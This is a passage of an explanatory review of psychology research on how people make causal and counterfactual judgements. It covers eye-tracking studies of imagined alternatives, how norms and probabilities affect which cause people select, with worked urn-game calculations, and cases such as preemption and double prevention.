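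| Group | Statement they rated | Eye movements landing on B's path without A |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | B would have gone through the gate if A had not been there | 22% |
| Causal | A caused B to go through the gate, or prevented it | 23% |
| Outcome | B went through the middle of the gate, or completely missed it | 6% |

The outcome group is the important comparison because people look ahead of moving objects even when nobody asks them about causes. In *Anticipation of Physical Causality Guides Eye Movements* (2016), for example, as people followed a moving target, their eyes slowed down before an expected collision. Looking ahead of the ball would therefore be weak evidence of counterfactual reasoning by itself. But the outcome group also had to follow B to the gate, and they rarely looked along the path it would have taken without A. The causal question changed where people looked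 in the same way as an explicit question about what would have happened.

### How the researchers classified each look

To include the rest of each clip, Gerstenberg and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers a sequence of unobserved states from a sequence of observations. Here the observations are positions of the gaze on the screen, and the unobserved state is the kind of look the viewer is making. The model allows seven kinds:

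- at A, or at B
- ahead to where A will go, or to where B will go
- to where A would go without B, or to where B would go without A
- anywhere else

The model gives a probability to every combination of looks and gaze positions:

P(looks, gaze) = P(L₀) × Π P(Lₜ | Lₜ₋₁) × P(Gₜ | Lₜ)

Lₜ is the kind of look at moment t, and Gₜ is the position of the gaze. The last term is high when the gaze is near where that kind of look should land. For a look at B, it is proportional to exp(−d/60), where d is the gaze's distance from B in pixels. For a look ahead, the model adds up similar terms for all of B's later positions, with less weight on those further in the future. For a counterfactual look, the model uses the positions B would have had without A, starting from the moment of the collision.

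The middle term is the probability of going from one kind of look to another, which the researchers estimated separately for each viewer. It stops the classification from changing with every brief eye movement. Suppose a viewer can look only at A or B, and has a 0.95 probability of making the same kind of look in the next video frame. She has been looking at B, and her gaze moves to a point 30 pixels from A and 120 from B. That position is about 4.5 times as likely if she is looking at A as if she is looking at B, but the probability that she is looking at A is only 19% after one frame. If her gaze stays there, the probability rises to 56% after two frames and 85% after three, or a tenth of a second.

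This analysis also found more counterfactual looks to B in the causal and counterfactual groups than in the outcome group, with no reliable difference between the causal and counterfactual groups. Those two groups also made more looks that the model classified as predictions of where A would go. Gerstenberg and colleagues suspect that some of these were counterfactual looks to B, because the two paths overlapped in many clips. The model's labels are therefore less certain after the collision than before it.

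People in the causal group made more counterfactual looks when B would have come close to the edge of the gate than when it would clearly have missed or gone in. We would expect this if they were trying to find out whether A made a difference, since close cases are harder to judge. They also gave less extreme ratings when they had made more of these looks (r = −0.31).

Participants who made more counterfactual looks also gave causal ratings that the counterfactual simulation model predicted better (r = 0.79). This is consistent with the model, but the correlation comes from only 10 people. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.32 to 0.95, so the true relationship could be weak or almost perfect. The correlation also does not show that looking caused the better fit, because more attentive people might both look around more and answer more consistently.

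### Prediction or counterfactual?

The 23% and 22% figures come entirely from before the collision, when a viewer might simply be asking where B will go if A does not hit it. Gerstenberg and colleagues accept that these are, strictly speaking, looks to where B would be in a hypothetical future, but reply that this may be the best way to get the information the causal question requires. A viewer can't say whether A caused the outcome until she has seen it, but B's original path is easier to work out before the collision changes it. She can remember that path and compare it with what happened. They also think it plausible that viewers go on simulating after the clip ends.

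The reply explains why people who care about the counterfactual would look early, but people who only make a prediction and notice whether it comes true would also look early. Gerstenberg's later clips, in which something relevant changes after the collision, can distinguish between these two explanations. The evidence from those clips consists of judgements, so recording gaze while people watch them would be a more direct test.

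Showing each clip twice makes the looks harder to interpret. On the second viewing, people already know that A will knock B off its path, so a look along that path is not a prediction of what B will do. This favours the counterfactual reading. But repetition also gave people time to adopt a deliberate strategy, especially as they rated the same kind of statement 18 times. This would be less of a worry if the looks were common on the first viewing, but the percentages for the three groups combine both viewings.

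Gaze also doesn't show how people work out the path. They may simulate it step by step or use a quick rule, such as extending a line. According to *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, researchers still disagree about how far people rely on simulation in physical scenes, and some recent experiments favour inflexible shortcuts. This disagreement matters for the simulation model but does little to support process theories, because a person who uses a shortcut to work out where B would have gone is still considering what would have happened.

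It is also unclear whether people need to move their eyes to make causal judgments. Gerstenberg told MIT News that eye movements may not accompany many kinds of counterfactual simulation, because people do the more abstract kinds entirely in their heads. In the billiard clips, looking along B's path might help viewers work out where B would have gone without A, or it might only reflect where their attention is. Researchers could test this by having viewers keep their eyes on a fixed point. If their causal ratings then depended less on what would have happened without A, looking must have been helping them.

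### Looking at a blank screen

In *Looking at Mental Images*, Krasich, O'Neill and De Brigard (2024) dealt with the problem of prediction by recording gaze after the event, when there was nothing left to watch. Their conference paper, *Eye-tracking mental simulation during retrospective causal reasoning* (2022), describes the method and results for 41 people.

Participants played a simple game as either a shooter or a goalie. A shooter sent the ball left or right, and the goalie moved left or right at the same moment. The ball scored if the two went to different sides. After watching what happened, the participant saw one of three prompts and then a blank screen:

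- "Remember" meant imagining what had just happened.
- "What if?" meant imagining what would have happened if the participant had moved the other way.
- "Cause" meant imagining how the participant's move had caused the ball to score or miss.

If the ball went right, the counterfactual ball would have gone left, so looks toward the actual and counterfactual paths land in different places. While watching the clip, participants did not know which prompt would follow, and their eye movements were almost the same whichever one did. Differences in eye movements on the blank screen are therefore unlikely to come from how they watched the clip.

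After "Remember", people mostly looked where the ball and goalie had gone. After "What if?", they looked more at where these would have gone. After "Cause", shooters looked more at these counterfactual locations than after "Remember", and about as much at the actual ones. A pure process theory predicts the same looks after "Cause" as after "Remember". When the ball had missed, the data were 83 times as likely if the increase in looks at counterfactual locations was real as if there was none. When it had scored, they were about 1,600 times as likely.

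The weaker of these two results, the one for missed shots, is the better evidence. When a shot to the right scored, the goalie had gone left, which is also where the ball would have gone if the shooter had shot the other way. A shooter thinking about the cause might therefore look left because she remembers that the goalie was out of the way. People do look at empty places when they remember what was there. *Gaze patterns during visual mental imagery reflect part-based generation* cites a finding that people recalling spoken facts tend to look at the spot where the speaker had appeared. When a shot to the right missed, both the ball and the goalie had gone right and nothing had happened on the left, so memory does not explain a look to the left.

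The results for goalies were unclear. After "Cause", they did not look reliably more at where the objects would have gone, although the difference was in the expected direction. They looked more at another region, on the lower left, which nobody had predicted. Krasich and colleagues suggest that some goalies may have imagined the ball moving differently, or that this finding was a fluke. They also think the goalie version had too little statistical power, because the regions of interest were smaller and some people hardly moved their eyes from the centre of the blank screen.

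This experiment answers the objection about prediction better than the billiard study does, but it is weaker evidence that people imagine alternatives without being asked. Participants had to imagine the opposite move on a third of the trials, which could have become a habit by the time they saw "Cause". The instructions also encouraged them to form a mental picture on every trial. Because moving the other way would always have changed the outcome, participants gave high causal ratings throughout, so the experiment could not test whether people who looked more at the alternative judged causes differently.

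### Hearing "if there had been"

*The Comprehension of Counterfactual Conditionals* (Orenes, García-Madruga and colleagues, 2019) used eye movements to test whether people who hear a counterfactual sentence think of both the facts and the alternative, as the narrow definition of counterfactual thought requires. Spanish students listened to short stories. In one, María is queuing in a fruit shop and hears someone say, "If there had been oranges, then there would have been pears." The screen showed four pictures: oranges and pears, oranges and pears crossed out, apples and strawberries, and apples and strawberries crossed out.

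In the first experiment, listeners on average began to look more at the oranges and pears about 0.3 seconds after the start of the word "oranges", and more at the crossed-out version after about 0.65 seconds. When the sentence was "If there are oranges, then there are pears", their looks at the crossed-out fruit decreased. Most individual listeners did not follow the average pattern, although the averages suggest that listeners quickly think of both the supposition and the facts, as *Imaginative Thought*, a review, says people do.

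| Version | Looked mainly at the fruit | Looked mainly at the crossed-out fruit | Looked at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, with instructions to look at what matched the story | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| Pictures, without those instructions | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Printed words, with the instructions | 9 | 8 | 5 |

Of the 63 people, 30 treated the counterfactual like an ordinary conditional and only 14 looked at both pictures. Orenes and colleagues combine these 14 with the 19 who looked mainly at the crossed-out fruit, because anyone who looks there has understood that there were no oranges. By that count, 33 people, about half the listeners, understood this.

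The other half of the listeners may also have considered both possibilities, since, as Orenes and colleagues point out, people can think about something without looking at it. Or some listeners may have had too little working memory to keep both possibilities in mind, or may have processed the sentence superficially and looked at whatever it mentioned. The researchers expect that more people would consider both possibilities if they already knew the facts, as viewers of the billiard clips do, instead of having to presume them. The listeners didn't have to judge causes, so the results concern how people understand counterfactual language, not whether they use counterfactuals to decide what caused what.

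### Working out what did happen

Eye movements can also show people changing their minds about a past event. In *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing*, Ramadan, Tang and colleagues (2025) had people track an invisible ball through an H-shaped maze. The ball goes left or right along the crossbar, then up or down to one of four exits. A click sounds when it enters the crossbar, when it turns, and when it reaches the exit. Participants know the ball's speed and the length of each arm, so they can work out the route from the times between clicks.

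Suppose the ball takes 0.5 seconds to cross the left half of the bar and 0.75 seconds to cross the right half, and the player judges the first interval at about 0.6 seconds. She guesses left. The second interval then seems to last almost 0.9 seconds, but the ball would take only 0.63 seconds to reach either exit on the left. It would take 0.88 seconds to reach one of the exits on the right, so she reconsiders and decides that the ball must have gone right.

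In an online experiment with 47 people, a model in which people first choose a side and sometimes reconsider it predicted the answers better than three alternatives. In one alternative, people weigh all four routes at once, and in another they never reconsider their first choice. The researchers then recorded the eye movements of four new participants in the laboratory. The participants' eyes often moved left or right early in a trial and sometimes switched sides later. They switched most when the two halves of the crossbar were similar in length, and more often after first looking to the wrong side. This pattern fits the model, but four people are too few to show how common it is.

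Going back takes effort because the player has to remember the timing of the clicks. In a simpler maze, answers were less accurate when people heard the clicks before they saw the maze. In another version, people saw only half the maze at first and could ask to see the other half. When the right exit was in the hidden half, people who were better at remembering the clicks asked to see that half more often.

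Ramadan and colleagues call this reconsideration counterfactual, but Gerstenberg and colleagues use the word differently. A viewer of the billiard clips knows that A hit B and imagines that A had not been there. The maze player does not know which way the ball went, and when she looks back to the right, she is considering that it may have gone there. In Pearl's terms, she is still inferring what happened from the evidence, so her eye movements do not show whether people judge causes by comparing actual events with an alternative.

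Gaze can also help show how people make such inferences. In *Looking into the past*, Beller, Xu and colleagues showed 30 people a still picture of a ball at the bottom of a box containing three obstacles, and asked which of three holes at the top it had fallen from. They compared a model that simulates the same number of drops from every hole with one that concentrates on promising holes and stops when the answer is fairly certain. Both predicted people's choices well (r above 0.9), but the selective model was much better at predicting how long they took (r = 0.75 against 0.23).

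The selective model also best predicted where people looked. Its mismatch score between predicted and actual gaze was 49, compared with 65 for the model that treats every hole equally and 71 for one based only on what was visible in the picture. People tended to look at places where a ball on a plausible route would have hit something, and to ignore collisions on unlikely routes. Nothing moved in the pictures, so they can't have been following a ball. The task tests something close to Pearl's first step, inferring the background facts from the evidence. A later paper, *Multimodal inference through mental simulation*, adds the sounds of the ball's collisions and reports that a selective model again captures people's judgements and eye movements. It includes the data from the earlier experiment, so it is not an independent replication.

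### Evidence from the brain

No one seems to have directly replicated the 2017 billiard study, though the blank-screen experiment comes closest. Brain recordings could provide evidence that does not depend on where people look. *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex* (Bougou, Pramod and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from two paralysed people with electrodes in the superior parietal lobule, an area towards the top and back of the brain.

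One of the two participants watched videos in which a rolling or thrown object either hit another object or missed it. Activity in this area differed between hits and misses about 0.4 seconds before contact. A statistical decoder trained on the videos of rolling objects also predicted hits and misses for thrown ones, and vice versa. The participant's gaze differed between hits and misses only in the videos of thrown objects, so gaze can't explain a signal common to both kinds of video.

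This is evidence that the brain predicts what is about to happen, but it doesn't show that the brain works out what would have happened otherwise. Researchers might test for that with the same method by training a decoder on ordinary hits and misses, then showing people a ball that something knocks off course. If the decoder could still tell, after the deflection, whether the ball would have hit its original target, the brain would be representing an event that never took place. The signal should also be stronger when people are judging what caused the outcome than when they are judging only the outcome, which is the comparison used in the billiard study. Researchers might also look for the signal in visual areas. *Inferring occluded projectile motion changes connectivity within a visuo-fronto-parietal network* cites evidence that early visual areas represent inferred physical events in much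 the same way as visible ones.

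## Choosing one cause among several

When someone drops a lit match and starts a forest fire, people say that the match caused the fire, not the oxygen in the air. The fire needed both, so people would count them equally if they only asked whether the forest would have burned without each one. Psychologists use the term causal selection for naming one of several contributing factors as "the" cause, or as more of a cause than the rest.

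Quillien and Lucas, in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, point out that someone could have a complete causal model of the fire and still have no opinion about which factor was more of a cause, so the model alone cannot explain the choice. One clue is that oxygen is almost always present, while lit matches are rare. In a place where people struck matches all day and a fire broke out only on the rare occasions when oxygen got in, we would probably say the oxygen caused it.

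### Rule-breakers and unlikely events

People are more likely to call an action the cause of an outcome if it breaks a rule, much as they are if it is unusual. In Knobe and Fraser's 2008 story, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. An assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem, although the problem depended just as much on the assistant.

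*Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) reviews the studies that followed. Readers agreed less that the professor caused the problem when professors in the story were also allowed to take pens. In another version, the assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while the professors always took them despite not being allowed to. Readers still tended to pick the professor, so the rule mattered more than how often each group took pens.

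When one factor is unusual, people also give the other factors less credit. Suppose Alex wins a board game if a coin lands heads and his two dice add up to more than a certain number. The coin lands heads and he rolls a 12. People agreed less strongly that he won because of the coin when he needed more than 11 than when he needed more than 2, although the coin was the same in both games.

In these examples, both factors were needed. Icard and colleagues predicted that when either factor alone was enough, people would give an unusual factor less credit, not more. They tested this with stories about two people, Billy and Suzy. In one, they enter a room at the same moment and set off a motion detector. The versions differed in whether Billy was supposed to be there and whether the detector needed one person or two. Each participant read one version of one story and rated from 1 to 7 how far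 they agreed that Billy caused the outcome. A second experiment replaced rule-breaking with unlikely events. The analyses covered 426 people in the first experiment and 370 in the second.

| | Broke a rule | Kept to the rules | Unlikely event | Likely event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both factors needed | 5.61 | 3.37 | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Either factor enough | 3.25 | 4.18 | 3.89 | 4.67 |

When the detector needed only one person, breaking the rule made Billy less of a cause.

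Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, measured how causal ratings change as events become more or less likely. In the study's scenario, Joe reaches into two boxes without looking, draws a green ball from one and a blue ball from the other, and wins a dollar. About 1,000 people rated whether drawing the green ball caused him to win in a game where he needed both colours, and about 1,000 others did so for a game where either colour was enough. The researchers varied the proportions of green balls in the first box and blue balls in the second from 10% to 100%, giving 100 combinations. Most people rated five of them.

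When Joe needed both colours, people gave the green ball more credit if green balls were rare and if blue balls were common. When either colour was enough, they gave it more credit if green balls were common. They also gave it slightly less credit if blue balls were common, which earlier experiments had not found.

Certainty had an unexpectedly large effect. When Joe needed both colours and every ball in the first box was green, the average rating of the green ball was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the trend in the other conditions predicted at least 0.41. When every ball in the second box was blue, the proportion of green balls in the first box made no difference unless every ball there was green.

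### Correlation across imagined alternatives

Quillien (2020) proposed the counterfactual effect-size model to explain such patterns. In this model, a person judges whether C caused E by imagining many ways the situation could have gone and working out, for each one, how much intervening on C would change E. Her rating depends on the average change multiplied by the standard deviation of C and divided by the standard deviation of E. If nothing influences both C and E, this scaled average equals the correlation between C and E across the imagined situations.

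In the original version, people imagine situations in proportion to how likely they were beforehand. Quillien and Lucas add that people also keep the situations they imagine close to what actually happened. The stability parameter of the extended structural model sets how close.

Suppose that 2 of the 10 balls in Joe's first box are green and 8 of the 10 in his second box are blue, and that he drew one of each. With a stability of 0.5, a person imagines him drawing green with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and blue with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. In 100 imagined rounds, she would expect these results:

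| Joe draws | Rounds | If he needs both | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and blue | 54 | wins | wins |
| Blue only | 36 | loses | wins |
| Green only | 6 | loses | wins |
| Neither | 4 | loses | loses |

The reversal comes mainly from the 36 rounds in which Joe draws only blue. He loses these rounds for lack of a green ball if he needs both colours, but wins them with the blue ball alone if either colour is enough. Across all 100 rounds, he wins with green or loses without it in 94 rounds when he needs both colours, but in only 64 when either is enough. For blue, the corresponding counts are 64 and 94.

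The correlations follow from two formulas, in which p is the probability of imagining the ball that she is rating and q is the probability of imagining the other one:

- Both needed: r = √[q(1 − p) / (1 − pq)]
- Either enough: r = √[p(1 − q) / (p + q − pq)]

For the green ball, r is √(0.9 × 0.4 / 0.46) = 0.88 when Joe needs both and √(0.6 × 0.1 / 0.96) = 0.25 when either is enough. The next table compares these results with those from a game in which 8 of the 10 balls in the first box are green, which raises p for green to 0.9.

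| Ball and rule | 2 green balls in 10 | 8 green balls in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Green, both needed | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Green, either enough | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Blue, both needed | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Blue, either enough | 0.61 | 0.30 |

All four changes go in the direction that Morris and colleagues found, including the one in the last row, which had not shown up in earlier experiments. The formulas also fit one of the results about certainty. If Joe needs both colours and is certain to draw blue, q is 1 and the correlation for green is 1 for any p below 1, so the proportion of green balls should make no difference.

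The model predicts the order of people's ratings better than their size. If either colour is enough and every ball in the second box is blue, Joe wins every imagined round, so drawing green never makes a difference. The model therefore predicts no credit for the green ball, but people's average rating was 0.64. Quillien and Lucas test only the pattern of ratings, because they do not assume that a given correlation always produces the same rating.

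### Games that separate two formulas

Icard and colleagues explain the reversal with a different formula:

strength = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

P(C) is the probability of imagining C, which is higher for events that are likely or within the rules. Necessity is whether E would have failed to happen without C, given everything else that happened. Sufficiency is how likely C is to bring about E when other things vary. People check whether C was necessary when they imagine it absent, and whether it is sufficient when they imagine it present. Because they usually imagine an unlikely cause absent, its strength depends mostly on whether it was necessary. If E requires both C and another factor, A, then C is necessary and its strength is 1 − P(C)(1 − P(A)). If either factor is enough, C is not necessary and its strength is P(C).

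In most two-factor games, this formula and the correlation predict similar patterns, so Quillien and Lucas designed games in which the predictions differ. In one, a player draws a ball from each of four urns and needs three coloured balls to win. Two of the urns have 1 coloured ball in 10, and the other two have 9 in 10. The player draws four coloured balls, so he would still have won without any one of them. Icard and colleagues' formula therefore gives more credit to the likely draws, while the correlation gives more to the unlikely ones. The 37 participants gave unlikely draws a mean rating of 6.45 out of 9 and likely ones 5.35.

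Another game has three urns of 20 balls, with 1, 10 and 19 coloured balls. The player draws a ball from each urn and needs two coloured balls to win. When all three balls were coloured, people gave the most credit to the urn with 10 (6.52, compared with 5.52 for the urn with 1 and 5.12 for the urn with 19). The model accounts for this because, in the imagined rounds, the player often misses with the first urn and succeeds with the last, so the middle urn often decides whether he wins.

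Other participants learned the same game but saw the player draw a black ball from the urn with 19 coloured balls and win with coloured balls from the other two urns. They gave more credit to the urn with a single coloured ball (7.65) than to the one with 10 (6.36). If people imagine rounds close to what happened, the player often draws black from the urn with 19 coloured balls and needs a coloured ball from both of the others. The urn with a single coloured ball is less likely to provide one.

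These two groups differed only in the facts of the round, so neither a general preference for rare events nor anything they learned while practising the game can explain why their rankings differed. The effect-size model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with the five mean ratings, compared with 0.25 for a version that ignores the facts and 0.67 for Icard and colleagues' formula. That formula did better than the effect-size model in a third game, where the player needed one orange and one purple ball (0.98 against 0.80). Each correlation comes from only five averages, so the reversal in people's rankings is better evidence than the exact figures.

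Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Plural Causes*, repeated the game with 356 people, using urns with 1, 10 and 19 coloured balls. Participants again gave the most credit to the middle urn, the one with 10. They also rated pairs of draws, as in "John won because he drew colored balls from boxes A and B". They gave the urns with 1 and 19 coloured balls about equal credit individually, but gave more credit to the pair with 10 and 19 than to the pair with 1 and 10. If they had averaged their ratings of single draws, they would have rated the two pairs about the same. The effect-size model predicts the difference if it treats the two draws as a single event. In a second experiment, however, Konuk and colleagues found patterns that existing theories did not predict, particularly when people explained why something had not happened.

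These studies all concern factors that people already accept as causes. People could identify those causes in another way, such as by checking what touched what, and compare alternatives only to rank them. The results therefore support the comparison claim for ranking causes, but not necessarily for identifying them.

Ranking causes in this way can help people predict and prevent events. Oxygen is present on many days without a fire, so knowing that it contributed to one fire does little to help anyone predict or prevent the next. According to *Learning from explanations*, listeners who know how the causes combine can also infer how normal a cause was from hearing a speaker cite it.

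### Does "cause" mean "to blame"?

A simpler explanation of the pen story is that readers disapprove of what the professor did. The psychologist Mark Alicke argues that the wish to blame someone distorts people's causal judgements. Samland and Waldmann explain in *How prescriptive norms influence causal inferences* that, on this view, people exaggerate a rule-breaker's influence, so they should also think the link between his action and the outcome is stronger. By contrast, the counterfactual account holds that rules affect only which cause people select and leave their causal model unchanged.

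Another possibility is that the question is ambiguous and people's answers aren't biased. "The professor caused the problem" can describe how the problem came about, or it can mean that the professor is accountable for it. *Two types of typicality* goes further and argues that in ordinary talk about agents, "cause" usually means something close to "responsible".

Some of the evidence for ambiguity comes from an experiment in which participants learned about the causes trial by trial, which draws attention to how the outcome comes about. *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions in Contexts of Norm Violations* reports that, with this procedure, rule-breaking no longer affected their causal judgements. If people always selected causes by imagining that rule-breakers had followed the rules, we would expect some effect to remain.

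But blame doesn't easily explain why the effect reverses. In one of Icard and colleagues' stories, a computer deletes some emails if anyone logs in, and two employees log in at the same moment. Readers thought the employee with permission was more of a cause than the one without it. If they were looking for someone to blame, or taking "caused" to mean "was responsible for", they should have picked the employee without permission.

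Games of chance are further evidence, because people give rare draws extra credit even though nobody has broken a rule. Quillien and Lucas also used a game like pinball, in which a top flipper sends a ball left or right to one of two lower flippers. That flipper then sends the ball either into a bucket, which wins the game, or off the screen. In every clip that counted, the player won, and 357 people rated whether he won because of the direction the top flipper sent the ball.

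Their mean rating was 7.11 out of 9 when the lower flipper on the other side pointed away from its bucket, and 4.95 when it pointed towards it. The ball never reached that flipper, so a theory based on contact or force cannot explain the difference any better than blame can. Even the direction in which the flipper usually pointed had a small effect, with a mean of 6.10 when that was away from the bucket and 5.91 when it was towards it.

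These results show that people select causes by comparing alternatives when blame is irrelevant, but they do not rule out that blame also affects judgements about people. In Icard and colleagues' experiments, when both factors were needed for the outcome, ratings rose by 2.2 points for a factor that broke a rule but by only 1.0 for an unlikely one. A separate tendency to blame rule-breakers could explain the difference. But when either factor was enough, ratings fell by about the same amount for rule-breakers (0.9) and unlikely events (0.8), whereas a tendency to blame should have made the fall smaller for rule-breakers. The two experiments also used different stories, so the comparison is rough.

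The one story with a good outcome, in which a car starts, provides better evidence that blame plays a separate role. Breaking a rule raised ratings less in that story than in the others. Icard and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to give a wrongdoer credit for something good.

The counterfactual account also has to assume that people imagine a rule-breaker keeping to the rules more readily than a rule-follower breaking them, and games of chance cannot test this assumption. When asked to come up with alternatives, people do tend to mention proper ones as well as common ones. But Icard and colleagues leave open how people combine what is proper with what is common, and Quillien and Lucas's formula includes only how common an event is.

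### Fitting individual people

Most of these studies asked each person only a few questions and averaged the answers. In their study of hormones in mice, Rehder and colleagues collected 56 judgements from each of 47 students, enough to fit models to each student separately. Each student made 23 ordinary predictions, 22 counterfactual judgements and 11 ratings of causes, such as how far a mouse had hormone D because it had hormone A.

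The researchers compared four models that all rate causes by their correlation with the effect but differ in how they generate the alternatives.

| How the model imagines alternatives | Students it fitted best | Average correlation with a student's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs the facts against what is usual (extended structural model) | 40% | 0.68 |
| Changes the background facts in a few random steps (exogenous sampler) | 29% | 0.68 |
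| Ignores the facts | 21% | 0.57 |
| Changes the hormones themselves in random steps (mutation sampler starting from the actual mouse) | 10% | 0.61 |

The exogenous sampler is the newer of the two models that fitted best, and takes its name from the exogenous variables that it changes. In the example of the bacon, the smoke alarm and the annoyed neighbours, it works like this:

1. Infer the background facts from what happened, as in the extended structural model.
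2. Start from these facts and change them in random steps, which gradually bring them back towards what is usual. After 12 steps, the probability of bacon has fallen from 1 to 0.60, and that of another source of annoyance from 0.27 to 0.22.
3. Treat the results as a new causal model and use it to answer the question. Without the alarm, the neighbours would have been annoyed with probability 0.22. Across the imagined situations, the neighbours' annoyance correlates with the alarm at 0.57 and with the bacon at 0.32, so the alarm gets more credit.

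With a stability of 0.5, the extended structural model gives almost the same correlations, 0.59 and 0.33, so the two models are hard to tell apart from ratings alone. The sampler's advantage is that it describes steps a person could take, so it can be used to predict how long people need and how much their answers vary. For instance, if people take fewer steps when they are in a hurry, their answers should stay closer to the facts. Rehder and colleagues did not test this prediction.

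The two best models predicted the average ratings of causes well (r = 0.95), but when the researchers calculated the correlation for each student separately, it averaged 0.73. Across all 56 judgements, each model explained only about half of the variation in a typical student's answers. Students gave different weight to the facts, and although they had all read the same description, some treated the links between hormones as almost certain and others as much weaker.

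For the mouse with all four hormones, both models predicted too little credit for the causes of D, especially A. In these models, A can affect D only through B, and a correlation weakens with each uncertain link in a chain. This distance may have affected the students' judgments less than it affects the models' predictions. No student answered the same question twice, so the data cannot show how much of the remaining variation a better model could explain and how much is inconsistency in the students' answers.

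## Cases where causal and counterfactual judgements come apart

In the studies of causal selection, people compared factors that had all made a difference to the outcome. The comparison claim is harder to reconcile with cases in which people accept only one of the statements "it would not have happened otherwise" and "it was the cause".

### Duplicates, backups and blocked rescues

The firing squad was a case of overdetermination, because either marksman's shot was enough to kill the prisoner. Spellman and Kincannon (2001) told participants about two people who independently shoot a common enemy at the same moment, one in the head and one in the heart. In one version the coroner finds that either shot alone would have killed him, and in the other that it took both. If one of them had not fired, he would have lived only in the second version. Yet participants called both shooters causes in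 both versions. *Causal–explanatory pluralism* (Lombrozo, 2010) reports that they gave higher causal ratings and longer jail sentences when either shot was enough. Causal ratings are not always so high in cases of overdetermination. In a study by Chang, they fell in the middle of the scale when two rocks broke a bottle at the same instant.

In pre-emption, one cause produces an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's rock smashes it a second before Billy's would have. *Cause and Burn* notes that people tend to say Suzy caused the bottle to break and Billy did not, even though it would have broken without her throw.

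In double prevention, one event prevents another that would have prevented the outcome. *Double Prevention, Causal Judgments, and Counterfactuals* (Henne and O'Neill, 2022) uses a story in which Mike accidentally knocks a bottle. Jack is about to catch it when Peter accidentally bumps into him, and the bottle falls and spills. The spill would not have happened if either Mike or Peter had been absent, but people tend to name only Mike as a cause.

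| Event | Would the outcome have happened without it? | Do people tend to call it a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| One of two fatal shots | yes | yes |
| Suzy's throw, which lands first | yes | yes |
| Billy's throw, which arrives too late | yes | no |
| Mike knocking the bottle | no | yes |
| Peter bumping into Jack | no | no |

The simple test of dependence gives the right answer in only two of the five cases (Billy's throw and Mike's knock). A process theory gives the right answer in all five, because the bullets, Suzy's rock and Mike all made contact. Wolff et al. (2010) argue that a process approach gives the more unified account of causation.

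Experiments by Clare Walsh and Steven Sloman in 2005 also suggest that people look for a mechanism linking cause to effect. When two people threw rocks at a bottle or rolled marbles at a coin, the vast majority of participants named only the person whose rock or marble arrived first. In another experiment, two people tried to remove a barrier so that a marble could hit a coin and make it land heads. Most participants said that neither person caused the coin to land heads, even though one of them had removed the barrier.

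This last finding is weaker evidence about double prevention than it looks, because the other person would have removed the barrier anyway, so the result did not depend on the person who removed it. In Chang's study of the toy train, the person who opened the gate received a mean rating above 6 out of 7 when the cards would otherwise have stayed up.

### Naming one event and undoing another

The psychologist David Mandel asked people what caused a man's death in a story and how it might have been avoided. In the story, one assassin gives the man a lethal dose of poison, but before it can work, a second assassin runs his car off the road and kills him. People named the crash as a cause of death more often than the poison. But when they listed ways the death might have been avoided, they did not undo the crash more often than the poison.

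Mandel (2003), in *Judgment Dissociation Theory*, explains the difference with two principles. When people look for causes, they focus on events that were sufficient to produce the actual outcome, such as the crash. When they reason counterfactually, they rely on categories they make up for the occasion. The category here might be "being murdered that day", and preventing the crash would not have saved the man from that.

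People's causal and counterfactual judgements can also differ when there is no backup cause. In a scenario from a 1996 study by Mandel and Lehman, a drunk driver swerves across the road and hits Mr Jones, who is driving home by an unusual route. People say the drunk driver caused the accident, but their "if only" thoughts are about Mr Jones taking his usual route. Byrne (2016), in *Counterfactual Thought*, suggests that people explain an outcome by picking out strong causes, which vary with the outcome, whereas in counterfactual thoughts they look for a way to prevent it by removing a condition that made it possible.

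The story about Mr Jones is a problem for the idea that people find causes by noticing what is easiest to undo. It is less of a problem for the comparison claim, because someone who thinks first of the route could still judge the driver to be a cause by imagining the evening without him. People do seem to make such comparisons. In another study that Byrne describes, a runner lost a race after a painkiller made her tired. People judged the painkiller to be more of a cause when another drug would have had no side effects than when the alternative would have tired her too. The poisoning is harder for the comparison claim to explain, because the man would still have died even if one imagines the events without the crash.

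Mandel also tested whether thinking about alternatives strengthens causal beliefs. In the first of three experiments in *Effect of Counterfactual and Factual Thinking on Causal Judgments* (2003), 192 students recalled a conflict with another person. Half thought of something that one of the two could have done differently, and half thought of something that one of them had actually done. They then rated how far that person had caused the conflict, could have prevented it, was to blame and had control. Overall, the effects of the two kinds of thinking did not differ reliably in any of the experiments. For conflicts that had begun within the past month, thinking about what had actually happened led to higher ratings than thinking about alternatives. These results count against the idea that "if only" thoughts have a special effect on causal beliefs, but they don't rule out that people compare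 alternatives without being prompted whenever they judge a cause.

### Two concepts of cause?

Causal pluralism is the view that people have more than one concept of cause. They might use a dependence concept in some situations and a process concept in others. Tania Lombrozo proposed that the choice depends on whether people explain an event by its purpose or by its mechanism. In an example she takes from William James, iron filings stay pressed against a card placed between them and a magnet, but Romeo will climb a wall to reach Juliet. A person with a goal would have found another way to reach it, so the route they actually took matters less.

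She tested this on double prevention with 64 people. In one story, Alice throws a juggling ball at a stereo's "on" button. Bob starts pulling out the power cord, but Carol steps on it, so the ball turns on the music. The other story had the same structure and was about an order for office pens. Each participant read a version in which Alice and Carol, or their counterparts, acted deliberately or by accident, and rated from 1 to 6 how appropriate it was to say that each had caused the outcome. When both acted deliberately, the ratings for Alice and Carol did not differ reliably. When both acted by accident, Alice's rating was higher. Each of these comparisons included only 16 people.

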